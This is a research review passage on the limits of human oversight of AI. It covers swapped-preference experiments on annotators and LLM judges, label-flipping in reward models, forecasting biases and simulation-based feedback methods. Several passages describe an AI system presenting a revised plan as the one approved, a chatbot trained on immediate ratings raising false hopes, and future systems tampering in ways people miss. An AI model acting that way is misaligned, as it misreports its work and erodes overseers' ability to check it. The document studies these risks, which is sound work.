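Companies train language models partly on choices that people, called annotators, make between pairs of AI answers. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether annotators would notice if the answer they chose was swapped for the one they rejected. The 50 participants, recruited online, each compared 20 pairs of answers. For ten of the pairs, they then saw a new page with a single answer, were told they had selected it, and were asked why. On four of these pages, it was the answer they had rejected. The page did not show the other answer or whether this one was A or B, so participants could check it only against their memory.

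The 50 participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of them objected to none. Wu then had language models sort the written reasons by which answer each reason drew on, and checked the results manually.

| What the reason drew on | Share of swaps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An objection to the swap | 9% | Says that this is not the answer they selected |
| The answer they had chosen | 34.5% | Praises details about Columbus that appear only in that answer |
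| The answer they had rejected | 21% | Praises a list of steps that appears only in that answer |
| Neither in particular | 35.5% | Calls it a good response |

One participant was choosing between two answers to the question of why Lucifer is called the "morning star", and picked the one explaining that people had associated the planet Venus with the Devil. The next page showed the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet and the brightest object in the night sky after the moon. The participant called this answer "specific and accurate".

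Participants clearly adopted the rejected answer in only 21% of the reasons they gave, and still defended their original choice in 34.5%. Grassi and colleagues counted an explanation as noticing the swap if it clearly referred to the original choice. By that rule, Wu's rate could be as high as 43.5%, rather than 9%. Nine of Wu's participants also seem to have noticed silently, since they objected to none of their swaps but described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards.

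Many of the original preferences may have been weak. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, and guessing would have produced about 50%. Annotators who find two answers almost equally good have little reason to object when they are shown the one they did not choose.

Wu also tested fifteen language models as judges, none of which is among today's leading models. Each chose an answer and explained why, then received a calm message crediting it with the opposite choice. Nine models almost never accepted the false claim, and the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. Some relied on their own written reasons to catch the error. When the transcript showed the choice without the reasons, one model's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Social pressure was more effective than misinformation, with thirteen models giving in at a median rate of 91.4%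 when the message credited them with their real choice but urged them to reconsider.

In a third experiment, Wu reversed some of the preference labels used to train two small reward models, which score answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. Reversing 10% of the labels reduced one model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, which a routine check could easily miss. Halving the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers required reversing about 16% of the labels for one model and 33% for the other.

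Wu argues that for training, it makes no difference whether annotators miss a swap or notice it and stay silent. But in the first experiment, participants had recorded their choices before the swap, so missing it did not make those choices wrong. The 9% is therefore weak evidence of how many labels in real training data are mistaken.

### Approving one plan and getting another

Suppose the hospital manager approves a rota that moves four nurses from the night shift to the evening shift. The system then finds a scheduling conflict, revises the rota to move five, and displays it under the heading "Your approved plan". As in the pension experiment, one item in a list has changed and the manager has no copy of the original. The manager may well miss the change, especially if the rota lists many shifts. This could happen without anyone intending it, if the system revises a plan and leaves the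 old heading in place. Software can compare the two versions exactly, so the manager need not rely on memory to catch the change.

Asking the manager to write down their reasons would be a weak safeguard. A confident, detailed explanation could come from a manager who had weighed this rota carefully, one who was remembering the earlier version, or one who had noticed the change and assumed it was deliberate. An explanation that doesn't fit the rota is more informative. If the manager writes that they approved it because it keeps six nurses on at night, but it keeps only five, they probably have a different rota in mind.

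The detection rates may not apply to plan approval, because participants had no reason to expect a swap, while a reviewer's job is to look for problems. Johansson and colleagues had no doubt that most participants would have spotted the swaps immediately if asked to find them. But a reviewer who has come to trust a system may be no more suspicious than a shopper at a tasting stand, and reviewers can also miss a dangerous command that was in the plan from the start.

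Missing a swap does not show that the first choice was arbitrary. When Johansson and colleagues did not swap people's choices, people chose the same face again 93.3% of the time. Hall and colleagues point out that if people who missed a reversal had no real opinion, half of the Swedish population would have no opinion on the most prominent moral issues of the day. To notice a swap, a person has to remember the first outcome and compare it with the second, and they can fail at either even if they chose for good reasons. The manager who overlooks the fifth nurse may have thought hard about moving the first four. Their approval is good evidence about the rota they read, but not about the one that takes effect.

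## Can people predict how an outcome will feel to live with?

Even if the rota takes effect unchanged, the nurses will judge it from working shifts that the manager has only read about. To approve it for the nurses' sake, the manager has to predict how they will feel on those shifts months later. Psychologists call this affective forecasting.

People predict very accurately whether an event will feel good or bad, according to *Affective forecasting*, Coleman's (2022) review for the Happier Lives Institute. They are worse at predicting how strong the feeling will be and how long it will last. They usually overestimate both, an error called the impact bias. In 1998 Daniel Gilbert and colleagues reported this bias in predictions about events such as a breakup and being granted or denied tenure, a permanent university post.

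### Why forecasts miss

One cause is focalism, which means attending only to the event and forgetting everything else that will be going on. Schkade and Kahneman found in 1998 that people in California and the American Midwest were about equally satisfied with their lives, at roughly 2.8 on a scale from −5 to +5. Both groups predicted that Californians would be about 0.6 points more satisfied. Californians liked their weather more, but weather affected their overall satisfaction less than people assumed. In another study, college football fans overestimated how much a win or a loss would affect their happiness, largely because they overestimated how much they would think about the game. Asking them to plan their other activities for the following days reduced the error but did not remove it.

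A second cause is immune neglect, which means overlooking one's own ability to cope. People explain what has happened to them and adjust to it, usually faster than they expect. Coleman cites a study of patients with an ostomy, an operation on the intestine. Those whose operation was reversible were less satisfied with their lives than those whose operation was permanent. Coleman attributes this to people adapting better to something they cannot change, though the two groups may also have differed in other ways.

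People expect their future feelings and tastes to resemble their present ones more than they will. They make a similar mistake when they predict another person's feelings by imagining themselves in that person's place. They also tend to imagine the moment of change rather than life after it, so someone asked about life as a blind person may picture going blind.

### An exam result, predicted and lived

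In *Accuracy and Artifact*, Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) tested such predictions on 181 psychology students. Two weeks before an exam, the students predicted how happy they would feel "in general" in the week after getting a grade that was lower than, the same as or higher than they expected. Two to seven days after getting their grades, they rated how happy they were feeling in general. Both ratings ran from 1 (not at all happy) to 9 (very happy).

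Half of the students answered only this standard question. The other half first predicted how happy they would feel about the grade itself and whether it would affect their overall mood. These extra questions were meant to clarify that "in general" did not mean "about your grade".

| Grade received | Standard question: predicted | Standard question: actual | Clarified question: predicted | Clarified question: actual |
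|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower than expected | 4.42 | 6.36 | 5.40 | 6.03 |
| As expected | 7.81 | 6.45 | 6.00 | 6.40 |
| Higher than expected | 8.27 | 6.55 | 6.78 | 5.44 |

With the standard question, students predicted a difference of almost four points between a disappointing grade and a pleasing one, but the actual difference was 0.2 points. The bottom row is uncertain because only about ten students in each half received a higher grade than they expected. The top row is more reliable, with about seventy students in each half. In that row, the clarifying questions reduced the average error from 1.94 points to 0.63.

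The students in the second half also rated how they felt about the grade itself, and their predictions of this feeling were accurate on average. Those with a disappointing grade had predicted 4.34 and reported 4.04. They were as unhappy about the grade as they had expected, but it had much less effect on the rest of their week.

Levine and colleagues concluded that the standard method exaggerates the impact bias. Someone who has just imagined a bad grade tends to interpret "in general, how happy will you feel?" as a question about the grade. Days later, the person is asked the same question with no mention of the exam and describes their overall mood. When another group of students reported how they had understood the first question, 63% chose "when my midterm grade comes to mind" over "most of the time". After the clarifying questions, 39% chose it.

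The pattern was similar for the 2008 US presidential election. Supporters of John McCain, the losing candidate, were much happier in general than they had predicted, but just as unhappy about Barack Obama's victory as they had predicted.

### How large is the error?

Levine and colleagues then combined 84 studies with 9,870 participants. Across all the studies, people overestimated how strongly they would feel by a Hedges's g of 0.55, which is interpreted much like Cohen's d. The size of the error depended heavily on how and when researchers asked about people's actual feelings.

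Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert, who had done much of the original research, argued in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that Levine and colleagues had left out studies that contradicted their claim, classified studies with a faulty scheme, pooled conditions designed to have opposite effects, and miscoded some results. The table shows how Wilson and Gilbert's corrections changed two of the estimates.

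| Question about actual feelings | Levine and colleagues | Wilson and Gilbert |
|---|---|---|
| In general, after a delay | 0.80 | – |
| About the event, after a delay | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| In general, immediately | 0.16 | – |
| About the event, immediately | −0.01 | 0.50, or 0.35 without the disputed studies |

Some of the disagreement was about what counts as a delay. Levine and colleagues had counted even a two-minute pause, which Wilson and Gilbert thought made no sense because people would still be thinking about the event. *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2013) tested this with a newspaper article about a child's death. People who had read only a summary predicted how bad the full article would make them feel, averaging 4.92 on a nine-point scale. Those who rated their feelings immediately after reading it averaged 4.33, which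 was not significantly lower. Those who first watched a neutral two-minute video averaged 2.93, so a short pause was enough to create a large apparent error in prediction.

Other disagreements were about individual studies. For example, Wilson and Gilbert counted a spring holiday as a good event when people predicted pleasant feelings and as a bad one when they predicted unpleasant feelings. Levine and colleagues replied that nobody had applied this rule to the other mixed events in the analysis, and that applying it would reverse the impact bias in many of Wilson and Gilbert's best-known studies.

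Levine and colleagues showed that even with the corrections, the error was larger for general mood after a delay than for the other kinds of question. This answers the objection that miscoding produced their pattern. But an error of 0.5 is not small, so the corrected figures are also hard to reconcile with the claim that people accurately predict their feelings about an event. Each of the two disputed rows is based on only seven studies, too few to settle the matter.

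Both sides agree that people overestimate how much an event will affect their general mood, partly because of focalism, and how often they will think about the event. They disagree about whether people also overestimate how strongly they will feel when they do think about it, and about how much of the error in predicting general mood comes from misunderstanding the question. In the exam study, students who were given the clarifying questions expected to think about their grade as much as the other students expected to. This counts against Wilson and Gilbert's suggestion that the questions had simply made students think about the rest of their lives.

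In a later paper from the same group, *When and Why People Misestimate Future Feelings*, Lench, Levine and colleagues (2019) studied 643 students who received exam grades and 706 Americans after the 2016 presidential election. People predicted how intensely they would feel about the event better than how often they would have those feelings or how the event would affect their mood. The error about mood grew over time. In follow-up experiments, people misjudged intensity when the event's importance to them changed, and misjudged frequency when they thought about it more or less often than expected. Lench and colleagues also note that people sometimes underestimate their feelings, such as how much they will enjoy talking to a stranger.

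Predictions that are right on average can still be badly wrong about individuals. In a 2012 meta-analysis, Mathieu and Gosling found an average correlation of 0.28 between the feelings people predicted and those they reported, so the people who expected to be most upset often weren't. Even when the exam students accurately predicted their average feelings about the grade, the correlation was 0.31, partly because "lower than expected" covered everything from a near miss to a fail. A manager might therefore predict the average reaction to a new rota fairly well and still be wrong about which nurses will find it unbearable.

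### Differences that only the chooser sees

A reviewer who compares two plans can make the loudspeaker buyer's mistake on behalf of people who will live with only one of them. In *Distinction Bias* (2004), Hsee and Zhang argued that this bias affects differences of degree more than differences of kind. Someone choosing between jobs is likely to overestimate how much happier they would be earning $70,000 than $60,000. They are less likely to overestimate the difference between an interesting job and a tedious one, because they would notice the tedium every day without comparing the two jobs.

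Hsee and Zhang asked 249 students to imagine that they had written a book of poems and were selling it on campus. Some students saw four possible sales figures and predicted how happy each would make them, from 1 to 9. The others saw one figure each.

| Copies sold | Happiness, all four figures seen | Happiness, one figure seen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.66 | 2.18 |
| 80 | 3.34 | 7.14 |
| 160 | 6.26 | 7.57 |
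| 240 | 8.54 | 7.86 |

Students who compared the figures thought that selling 240 copies would make them 5.2 points happier than selling 80. The difference was 0.7 points between groups who saw only one of those figures. But comparing made students underestimate the difference between selling no copies, a failure, and selling 80, a success. When the researchers replaced sales figures with a professor's grades, which students can easily judge alone, students who compared outcomes and students who saw only one gave almost identical answers.

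Nobody in that experiment actually sold poems, but another experiment, with 243 students in China, used real experiences and resembles plan approval more closely. One option was to write about a personal failure while eating a 15-gram chocolate, and the other was to write about a success while eating a 5-gram chocolate. Some students chose for other people and were told to pick whatever would make those people happiest. They knew that the recipients would never learn about the other option.

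Of these choosers, 65% picked recalling a failure and getting the larger chocolate. On a scale from −4 to +4, people given that combination rated their experience at −0.71, while people given the success and the smaller chocolate rated theirs at 2.41. The choosers had predicted that the larger chocolate would be 2.2 points more enjoyable than the smaller one, but recipients enjoyed the two about equally. The choosers also predicted that recalling a failure would feel only slightly unpleasant (−0.58), but recipients rated it much worse (−2.23).

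In *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes* (2021), Anvari, Olsen and colleagues repeated two of Hsee and Zhang's experiments with 824 people recruited online. They reproduced the poem-book result. The other original experiment compared predictions with how people felt after reading lists of 10 or 25 pleasant or unpleasant words. In the replication, people copied and pasted the words, and those who compared the lists did not consistently overestimate the effect of a longer one. The evidence is therefore good that comparison magnifies the differences people imagine, but weaker that it leads them to misjudge real experiences. Anvari and colleagues did not repeat the chocolate experiment, which bears directly on the second claim.

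### Illness seen from outside

The gap between imagining an outcome and living with it matters in medicine because health services often have to compare the value of treatments for different conditions. People without a disability or chronic illness tend to rate life with it as worse than the people who have it do. Coleman describes a study by Riis and colleagues of people on haemodialysis, which uses a machine to filter the blood of patients whose kidneys have failed. On a scale from −2 to +2, the patients' average mood was 0.7 and healthy people's was 0.8, but the healthy people predicted that their own mood on dialysis would be −0.4.

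In a study by Walsh and Ayton, healthy people rated their happiness at 6.3 out of 9 and guessed that people with a condition such as diabetes, asthma or epilepsy would rate theirs at 3.9. People with such conditions rated their happiness at 5.9.

Patients can be wrong about life without the illness too. The dialysis patients thought their mood would be 1.2 if they were healthy, well above what healthy people reported. In another study, kidney patients expected a transplant to raise their quality of life by about 25 points out of 100, but a year after the operation they reported a rise of 15. So although patients know more than strangers about living with their condition, they may not know more about how much a cure would change their lives.

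Not every condition looks worse from outside than it is to live with. Coleman says people expect depression to be easier to adapt to than paraplegia, when the reverse is more often true. A person with a physical disability doesn't have to think about it constantly, but depression affects what a person thinks about. Coleman also cites evidence that people with chronic pain are less satisfied with their lives than people with severe physical impairments.

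### Whose rating should count?

Many health economists compare treatments using quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. A year in full health counts as 1, and a year with an illness counts as a fraction that depends on how bad people judge the illness to be. Coleman argues that researchers should get these judgments from people who have the illness, because outsiders are guessing about an experience they have not had.

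Using the public's ratings instead of patients' can help or harm the same patients, depending on the treatment. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the public values a year with a disability at 0.5 and people who have the disability value it at 0.8. Curing one person for ten years is then worth 10 × (1 − 0.5) = 5 QALYs by the public's rating, but only 2 by the patients'. Extending a disabled person's life by ten years, without curing the disability, is worth 5 QALYs by the public's rating and 8 by the patients'. A hospital that uses the public's ratings will put more into cures and less into keeping disabled people alive than one that uses the patients'.

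Adaptation complicates the case for relying on patients. A person who can no longer climb stairs may become as cheerful as before by replacing hiking with other pleasures. That person has lost little if only mood matters, but the loss remains if it also matters what people are able to do. Levine and colleagues make a related point about grief. Years after a child's death, the parents' general mood may have recovered, and they may feel intense distress only when they think about the death. Nobody would conclude from this that the death had stopped mattering, or that the parents should take less care of their other children.

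Patients may also change how they use the scale. For example, a woman's life might be at 7 on a fixed scale where 10 is the best life she can imagine, then drop to 5 when she falls ill. If she now thinks of 7 as the best life open to her, she might report 5/7 of the maximum, or about 7 out of 10, as before. She would also still report 7 if she had truly adapted, so her rating alone doesn't show whether she adapted or changed how she uses the scale.

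The transplant study shows how hard this is to resolve. After the operation, patients remembered their earlier quality of life as much lower than they had rated it at the time. They may have misremembered, or they may have realized only once they were healthy how poor their earlier life was, in which case the improvement was larger than 15 points. Coleman doubts that changes over time in how people use rating scales are a serious problem. If Coleman is right, the small gap in mood between dialysis patients and healthy people mostly reflects adaptation. Even then, mood might not be the right thing to measure.

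### When a bad forecast changes the verdict

Exaggeration alone need not lead to a wrong decision. Suppose that a plan would bring people a benefit B and a harm H, that both are measurable in the same units, and that a fully informed reviewer would accept it whenever B is larger than H. An actual reviewer multiplies the benefit by b and the harm by h, and so accepts the plan when

bB > hH, which is the same as B/H > h/b.

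If a reviewer doubles both the benefit (B) and the harm (H), the factors cancel and the verdict is correct. Mistakes can arise when the reviewer exaggerates one more than the other. If B = 6 and H = 4, the ratio of benefit to harm is 1.5 and the reviewer should approve the plan. A reviewer who doubles only the harm requires a ratio above 2 and rejects it. If B = 3 and H = 4, the ratio is 0.75 and the reviewer should reject the plan, but one who doubles only the benefit requires a ratio above 0.5 and approves it.

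False rejections are therefore likely when a plan's main drawback is a change that people would get used to. A manager might refuse to move a clinic to another building because the staff would hate leaving, when most of them would have settled in within a month. Overlooking that people also get used to benefits leads to false approvals. The manager might pay for a grand new entrance hall that staff and patients soon stop noticing.

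False approvals are also likely when a harm is hard to imagine and keeps drawing people's attention, as chronic pain and depression do. Projection increases the risk if the reviewer's situation is more comfortable. For example, a manager who sleeps well and works days may approve rotating night shifts that the nurses come to dread.

Distinction bias can cause either mistake, depending on which plan has the larger number. Suppose one ward design gives each patient 20 square metres beside a noisy lift, and another gives 17 square metres in a quiet room. A manager who compares the floor plans may approve the first. Patients in those rooms will hear the lift every night but never see the smaller rooms that theirs were compared with. If only the quiet design were up for approval and the manager compared it with the hospital's existing 20-square-metre rooms, they might refuse it because they overrate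 the same three square metres.

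## Does a more concrete picture of an outcome make judgment steadier?

A manager who misjudges a plan after only reading about it might judge it better after seeing a simulation of its outcome. For a new hospital rota, an AI system could show the manager a simulated night on the ward instead of a written description. Doctors have tried something similar with patients deciding what treatment they would want in a condition they have never experienced.

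### A two-minute film about dementia

Volandes, Paasche-Orlow and colleagues (2009), in *Video decision support tool for advance care planning in dementia*, studied 200 people aged 65 or over at clinics in Boston. All heard a description of advanced dementia, an incurable illness in which people can no longer communicate understandably, walk without help or feed themselves. Then 94 of them, chosen at random, watched a two-minute film of a woman with the illness who does not respond when people talk to her and needs others to push her wheelchair and feed her.

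Participants then chose whether they would want life-prolonging, limited or comfort care if they developed advanced dementia. Life-prolonging care included resuscitation and intensive care. Limited care included hospital admission and antibiotics, but not resuscitation. Comfort care included only treatment to relieve symptoms.

| | Description only | Description and film |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort care | 64% | 86% |
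| Limited care | 19% | 9% |
| Life-prolonging care | 14% | 4% |
| Uncertain | 3% | 1% |
| Changed their answer six weeks later | 29% | 6% |
| Knowledge of dementia, out of 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 |

Part of the difference in stability arises because nearly everyone in the film group picked the same option, so fewer of their answers would change by chance. If everyone had answered at random both times, in the proportions shown, 53% of the group without the film and 25% of the film group would have changed their answers. The kappa statistic corrects for this, with 0 meaning no more agreement than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. It was 0.35 without the film and 0.79 with it, so the film group was still much steadier. However, the researcher who made the follow-up calls had also shot the film and knew who had seen it.

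It is less clear whether the film group was better informed. The quiz covered whether advanced dementia is curable and whether patients can communicate, recognise relatives, walk and feed themselves. Three of those answers were visible in the film. A higher score therefore shows that people took in what they saw, but not that they understood the treatments, which the interviewers described only in words.

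Healthy people tend to overestimate how bad an illness is to live with, and the film may also have strengthened that mistake, since it was about what a woman could no longer do. The move towards comfort care could reflect a better understanding of the illness or a stronger form of the mistake. Researchers could compare predictions about kidney disease with patients' own reports, but people with advanced dementia cannot give such reports.

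### Large changes in choice, small changes in knowledge

Later trials found even larger shifts. *Shared decision-making interventions in neuro-oncology practice*, a 2025 review, describes an experiment by El-Jawahri and colleagues with 50 patients who had malignant glioma, a brain cancer. The researchers' six-minute film showed the three levels of care themselves. Of the patients who watched it, 91% chose comfort care, compared with 22% of those who did not, yet the Viewers' average knowledge score was only 0.7 points higher (5.3 versus 4.6).

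*Association of Communication Interventions to Discuss Code Status With Patient Decisions* summarises a trial that tested a film combined with a checklist in 246 heart failure patients. Of the patients who received both, 68% declined resuscitation, compared with 35% of those who only heard a description. The patients who received both also had higher knowledge scores, averaging 4.1 compared with 3.0.

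These results do not prove that the films worked through emotion. A film could have changed a person's choice by teaching a single fact that the quiz did not test, such as what resuscitation does to a frail body. But the quiz scores cannot show that the new choices were better.

*Enhancing shared and surrogate decision making for people living with dementia* describes a trial with a longer follow-up, in which Hanson and colleagues studied 302 pairs of nursing home residents with advanced dementia and the relatives who made decisions for them. Half of the relatives watched an 18-minute film and then had a structured meeting with staff. After three months, these relatives were no more likely than the others to agree with clinicians about the goals of care. By nine months or the resident's death, 88% of them felt that they agreed, compared with 71% of the others. The meeting may have contributed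 as much as the film.

The evidence on stability is encouraging but narrower, because it rests largely on one group's films about one illness. *Digital Decision Aids to Support Decision-Making in Palliative and End-of-Life Dementia Care*, a 2025 review, takes this evidence from studies by Volandes and colleagues.

### Vivid events and detailed stories

A reviewer has to judge how likely an outcome is as well as how bad it would be. People often estimate how common something is by how easily they can recall or imagine examples, which is called the availability heuristic. In a study described in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), people estimated how many Americans died each year from 41 causes. They put deaths from tornadoes at 564, when the true figure was about 99, and deaths from diabetes at 1,476, when it was about 38,950. In general, they overestimated deaths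 from dramatic causes and underestimated deaths from undramatic ones that kill one person at a time.

Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) reported in *Judged frequency of lethal events* that participants could not correct for these biases even when told to avoid them.

News coverage may be partly responsible. Two American newspapers ran about three times as many articles on homicides as on deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. Participants' estimates closely followed the coverage, even after the researchers adjusted for how common each cause was. But Slovic and colleagues point out that public concern can also shape what newspapers print. A correlation with one year's news coverage also doesn't show what a short simulation would do to a reviewer's estimates, though it is a reason to worry about a presentation that animates the shorter queue and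 mentions the risk of drug errors in a line of text.

A simulation also has to add detail. To show "longer waits at night", it must depict a particular night with particular patients, and each added detail makes the exact scene less likely. "The software fails during a storm" cannot be more probable than "the software fails", because every case of the first is also a case of the second. It may still sound more believable, because the storm suggests a cause.

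People make a related mistake with "or". Carlson and Yates (1989), in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found that people very often judged "A or B" to be less likely than one of the two events alone, which it can never be. They seemed to be averaging the two likelihoods. If people also average when they judge "A and B", adding a likely detail can make a story more convincing. Suppose a software failure seems 10% likely and a storm seems 70% likely. The average is 40%, but the chance of both cannot be higher than 10%.

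### Principles and particular cases

A reviewer's moral verdict on a concrete case can also conflict with their own principles. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) use the trolley problem to show why ordinary cases may hide such conflicts. A train is heading towards several people, and the conductor could divert it onto a track with one person on it. Someone who wants the fewest deaths would divert it, while someone who believes it is wrong to actively harm a person might not. If one of the tracks is empty, both would choose the empty track, so no number of these easy cases would distinguish their views.

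The same conflict can arise within one person. A hospital manager might sincerely believe that the hospital should always save as many lives as possible, then refuse a plan that does so after watching a simulation in which a recognisable patient loses a bed and dies. The simulation may have revealed something the principle left out, or it may have given that patient more weight because the others appear only as a number. We cannot tell which from the refusal alone. Kahneman's "dumbfounded" respondents, who saw that their answers about saving and losing lives conflicted, were in a similar position.

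### Missing branches

Even a vivid film of a ward leaves things out, and people are poor at noticing what is missing. The classic experiment is in Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein's *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012). A fault tree is a diagram of the ways a system can fail, with a branch for each kind of cause. This one covered reasons a car might not start.

Students saw a tree diagram of reasons a car might not start, imagined 100 delays caused by cars that would not start, and estimated how many came from each branch. Some saw the full tree, with six named branches and a seventh called "all other problems". Others saw a tree with three of the named branches missing. Their instructions warned that the listed categories probably did not cover every possibility. The researchers later repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

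| Share of failures blamed on | Students, full tree | Students, pruned tree | Mechanics, full tree | Mechanics, pruned tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26% | 43% | 41% | 48% |
| Fuel system | 19% | 31% | 10% | 23% |
| Engine | 8% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Starting system, ignition and mischief | 39% | not listed | 38% | not listed |
| All other problems | 8% | 14% | 6% | 22% |

Removing branches from a diagram does not change what goes wrong with cars, so the students with the pruned tree should have added the missing 39% to "all other problems", for a total of 47%. They gave it 14% and spread most of the rest across the branches they could see. The same thing happened with a different pruned tree, which left out the battery, fuel and engine branches. "All other problems" should have risen to 61% but reached only 23%.

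The students moved about 16% of the missing share into "all other problems", and the mechanics moved about 41%. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students, which slightly understates the mechanics' advantage. Only 29 mechanics took part, so the size of that advantage is uncertain, and they still overlooked more than half of what was missing.

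A second study found that people who saw a pruned tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start for any reason. This matters more for plan approval than the misplaced percentages do. If a presentation leaves out three ways a plan could go wrong, the reviewer may see the remaining risks as larger but the whole plan as safer.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people underestimate the likelihood of causes left out of a fault tree. People may fail to think of the missing causes (availability), count them under a remaining branch (ambiguity), or trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important (credibility). A reminder could help with the first problem. The third is harder to fix in plan approval, because reviewers have good reason to trust the lists of a system that has been right many times.

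### Naming a possibility makes it seem likelier

Doctors also give too little weight to what a list leaves out. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, asked 59 hospital doctors about a young woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half estimated the chances of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half's list also named appendicitis and two other conditions. The doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" 50%, while those with the long list gave those three conditions and "none of the above" a combined 69%. The long-list group also put gastroenteritis at 16%, compared with 31% in the short-list group.

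Support theory, developed by Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, offers an explanation. It holds that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so the same event can get different probabilities under different descriptions. If s(H) is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for a possibility H, and s(A) is the strength for its alternative, then

judged probability of H = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A)).

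Listing the parts of H, which the theory calls unpacking, usually brings more evidence to mind. In an invented example, "this plan will cause a serious problem" has a strength of 2 and "it will not" has a strength of 6, so the judged risk is 2/8 = 25%. If the page instead names three kinds of problem, each with a strength of 1.5, the judged risk of the same plan rises to 4.5/10.5 = 43%.

Experts in other fields and situations show the effect too:

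- Experienced auditors more than doubled their estimate of how likely something was when researchers split it into four equivalent parts, as *Auditor Probability Judgments* reports.
- Each of 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv estimated the chance of one of four outcomes for the same heart attack patient. The outcomes covered every possibility, but the average estimates added up to 164%.

When medical students considered only two outcomes, surviving the hospital stay or dying during it, their estimates added up to 99%. The excess therefore seems to come from comparing one named possibility with several unnamed ones.

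The effect can extend to decisions. Redelmeier and colleagues gave 148 medical students the case of a woman with a fever and a headache, and told all of them that many diagnoses were possible. Of the students whose text named only sinusitis as an example, 20% recommended a brain scan, compared with 32% of those whose text also named four more serious conditions.

Longer lists do not always raise the estimate. Other researchers found that unpacking a category into typical examples had no effect, while unpacking it into atypical ones lowered the estimate. A page that illustrates "possible harms" with a few far-fetched accidents could therefore make harm seem less likely than a page with no examples.

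### Why an omitted consequence gets no verdict

A reviewer can at least react to a harm that is described misleadingly. If the description omits the harm and the reviewer doesn't think of it, they form no opinion about it. They then approve the plan as written, without considering a harm the system could cause by carrying it out.

This limits how accurate even an ideal reviewer can be. A reviewer cannot tell apart plans that would produce exactly the same page. If a share q of those plans have an unlisted consequence that would lead a fully informed reviewer to reject them, approving all the plans wrongly approves a share q, and rejecting them all wrongly rejects a share 1 − q. Without further information, the error rate cannot fall below the smaller of the two. If q is 20%, the best possible reviewer is wrong one time in five.

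Tests of consistency would not reveal that a description leaves out a consequence. The reviewer could give the same verdict under every wording and on every day, since no version of the page includes the consequence. A film would not help either, unless somebody had thought to show it. Suppose that the night nurses in the hospital's rota also check the drug deliveries for another ward. A detailed simulation of the emergency department would not show the manager this, and neither would a single paragraph about the department. The simulation might even do more harm, if a realistic picture is easier to mistake for a complete one.

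The manager can ask whether the plan has any other effects, but a similarly broad prompt, "all other problems", led the students to recover only a small part of what was missing. Redelmeier and colleagues suggest that doctors break broad categories into specific possibilities. A manager could likewise ask separately about other wards, families and next winter, though someone still has to think of these categories.

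### Judging behaviour before it happens

Machine-learning researchers have tried to find the missing cases automatically. In ReQueST, an early method that Reddy and colleagues introduced in 2019, a person labels simulated behaviour before an agent acts. The system first learns a model of its surroundings, which it uses to compose sequences of events. The person labels these sequences as good, unsafe or neutral, and the system learns to predict the labels. An agent then acts on the predictions.

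The method composes four kinds of example for the person to label, rather than showing only what the agent would choose to do: those whose label is most uncertain, those it predicts the person will like most, those it predicts they will like least, and those unlike anything they have labelled before. The second kind can expose behaviour that the system wrongly rates as good. The third shows dangers that might never arise in ordinary training.

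In one test, an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding a trap that was far from where it started in training. Earlier methods collected feedback only on behaviour that occurred during training, so they never learned about the trap. Their agents failed 75% of the time when the researchers started them near it. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe position without visiting one, and its agent never entered the trap.

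Nobody's judgment was on trial in these experiments, because the "users" were programs that always gave the correct label. But one result bears on how concrete a presentation should be. The system picks the imagined sequence τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ),

where J measures how useful a label would be, p measures how realistic the sequence is, and λ sets the balance between them. With a low λ, the system can ask about strange and revealing situations, but a person may not be able to make sense of them. With a high λ, the examples are easier to understand but stay closer to what the system has already seen. The best setting varied from task to task.

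A later version used feedback from real people. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) trained an agent to collect apples in a simulated arena without falling off the edge. Contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena so that the system could learn to generate clips of it. Others then spent 10 hours watching short generated clips and drawing a curve to rate how well the agent was doing at each moment. Training involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than a standard method, and all of them were by contractors exploring the arena. The trained agent collected two of the three apples on average. The standard agent collected all three but fell more than 900 times while learning.

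Rahtz and colleagues note that their method works best when there is some warning of danger, as there is near a cliff edge. By contrast, a robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor looks safe until it lets go. The method also assumes that people can recognise unsafe situations, but the researchers expect that future systems may find ways of tampering that people cannot recognise.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people rate a chatbot differently after learning the outcome. In the study, 200 people asked a chatbot about products whose features they could not see, such as whether a television had the resolution they needed. They decided whether to buy, rated the chatbot from 1 to 5, and rated it again after buyers had learned whether the product met their requirement. One chatbot was trained on ratings given straight after a conversation. Its average score fell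 from 3.74 to 2.65 in the second rating, and 64% of its buyers regretted their purchase. Another was trained on ratings that a language model, in place of a human, gave after a simulated outcome. Its average score barely changed, from 3.69 to 3.71, and 23% of its buyers regretted their purchase.

The people in this study learned facts about the products, so their second ratings do not show how well they would judge from a forecast that might be wrong. The simulation also covered little beyond whether the purchase met the buyer's needs. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulation can improve training if it does not depend on what the chatbot told the customer, because the chatbot then gains nothing by raising false hopes. The simulation lacks this independence when the same AI system proposes a plan and produces the simulation that its reviewer watches.

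## Are bad outcomes recognised more reliably than good ones are ranked?

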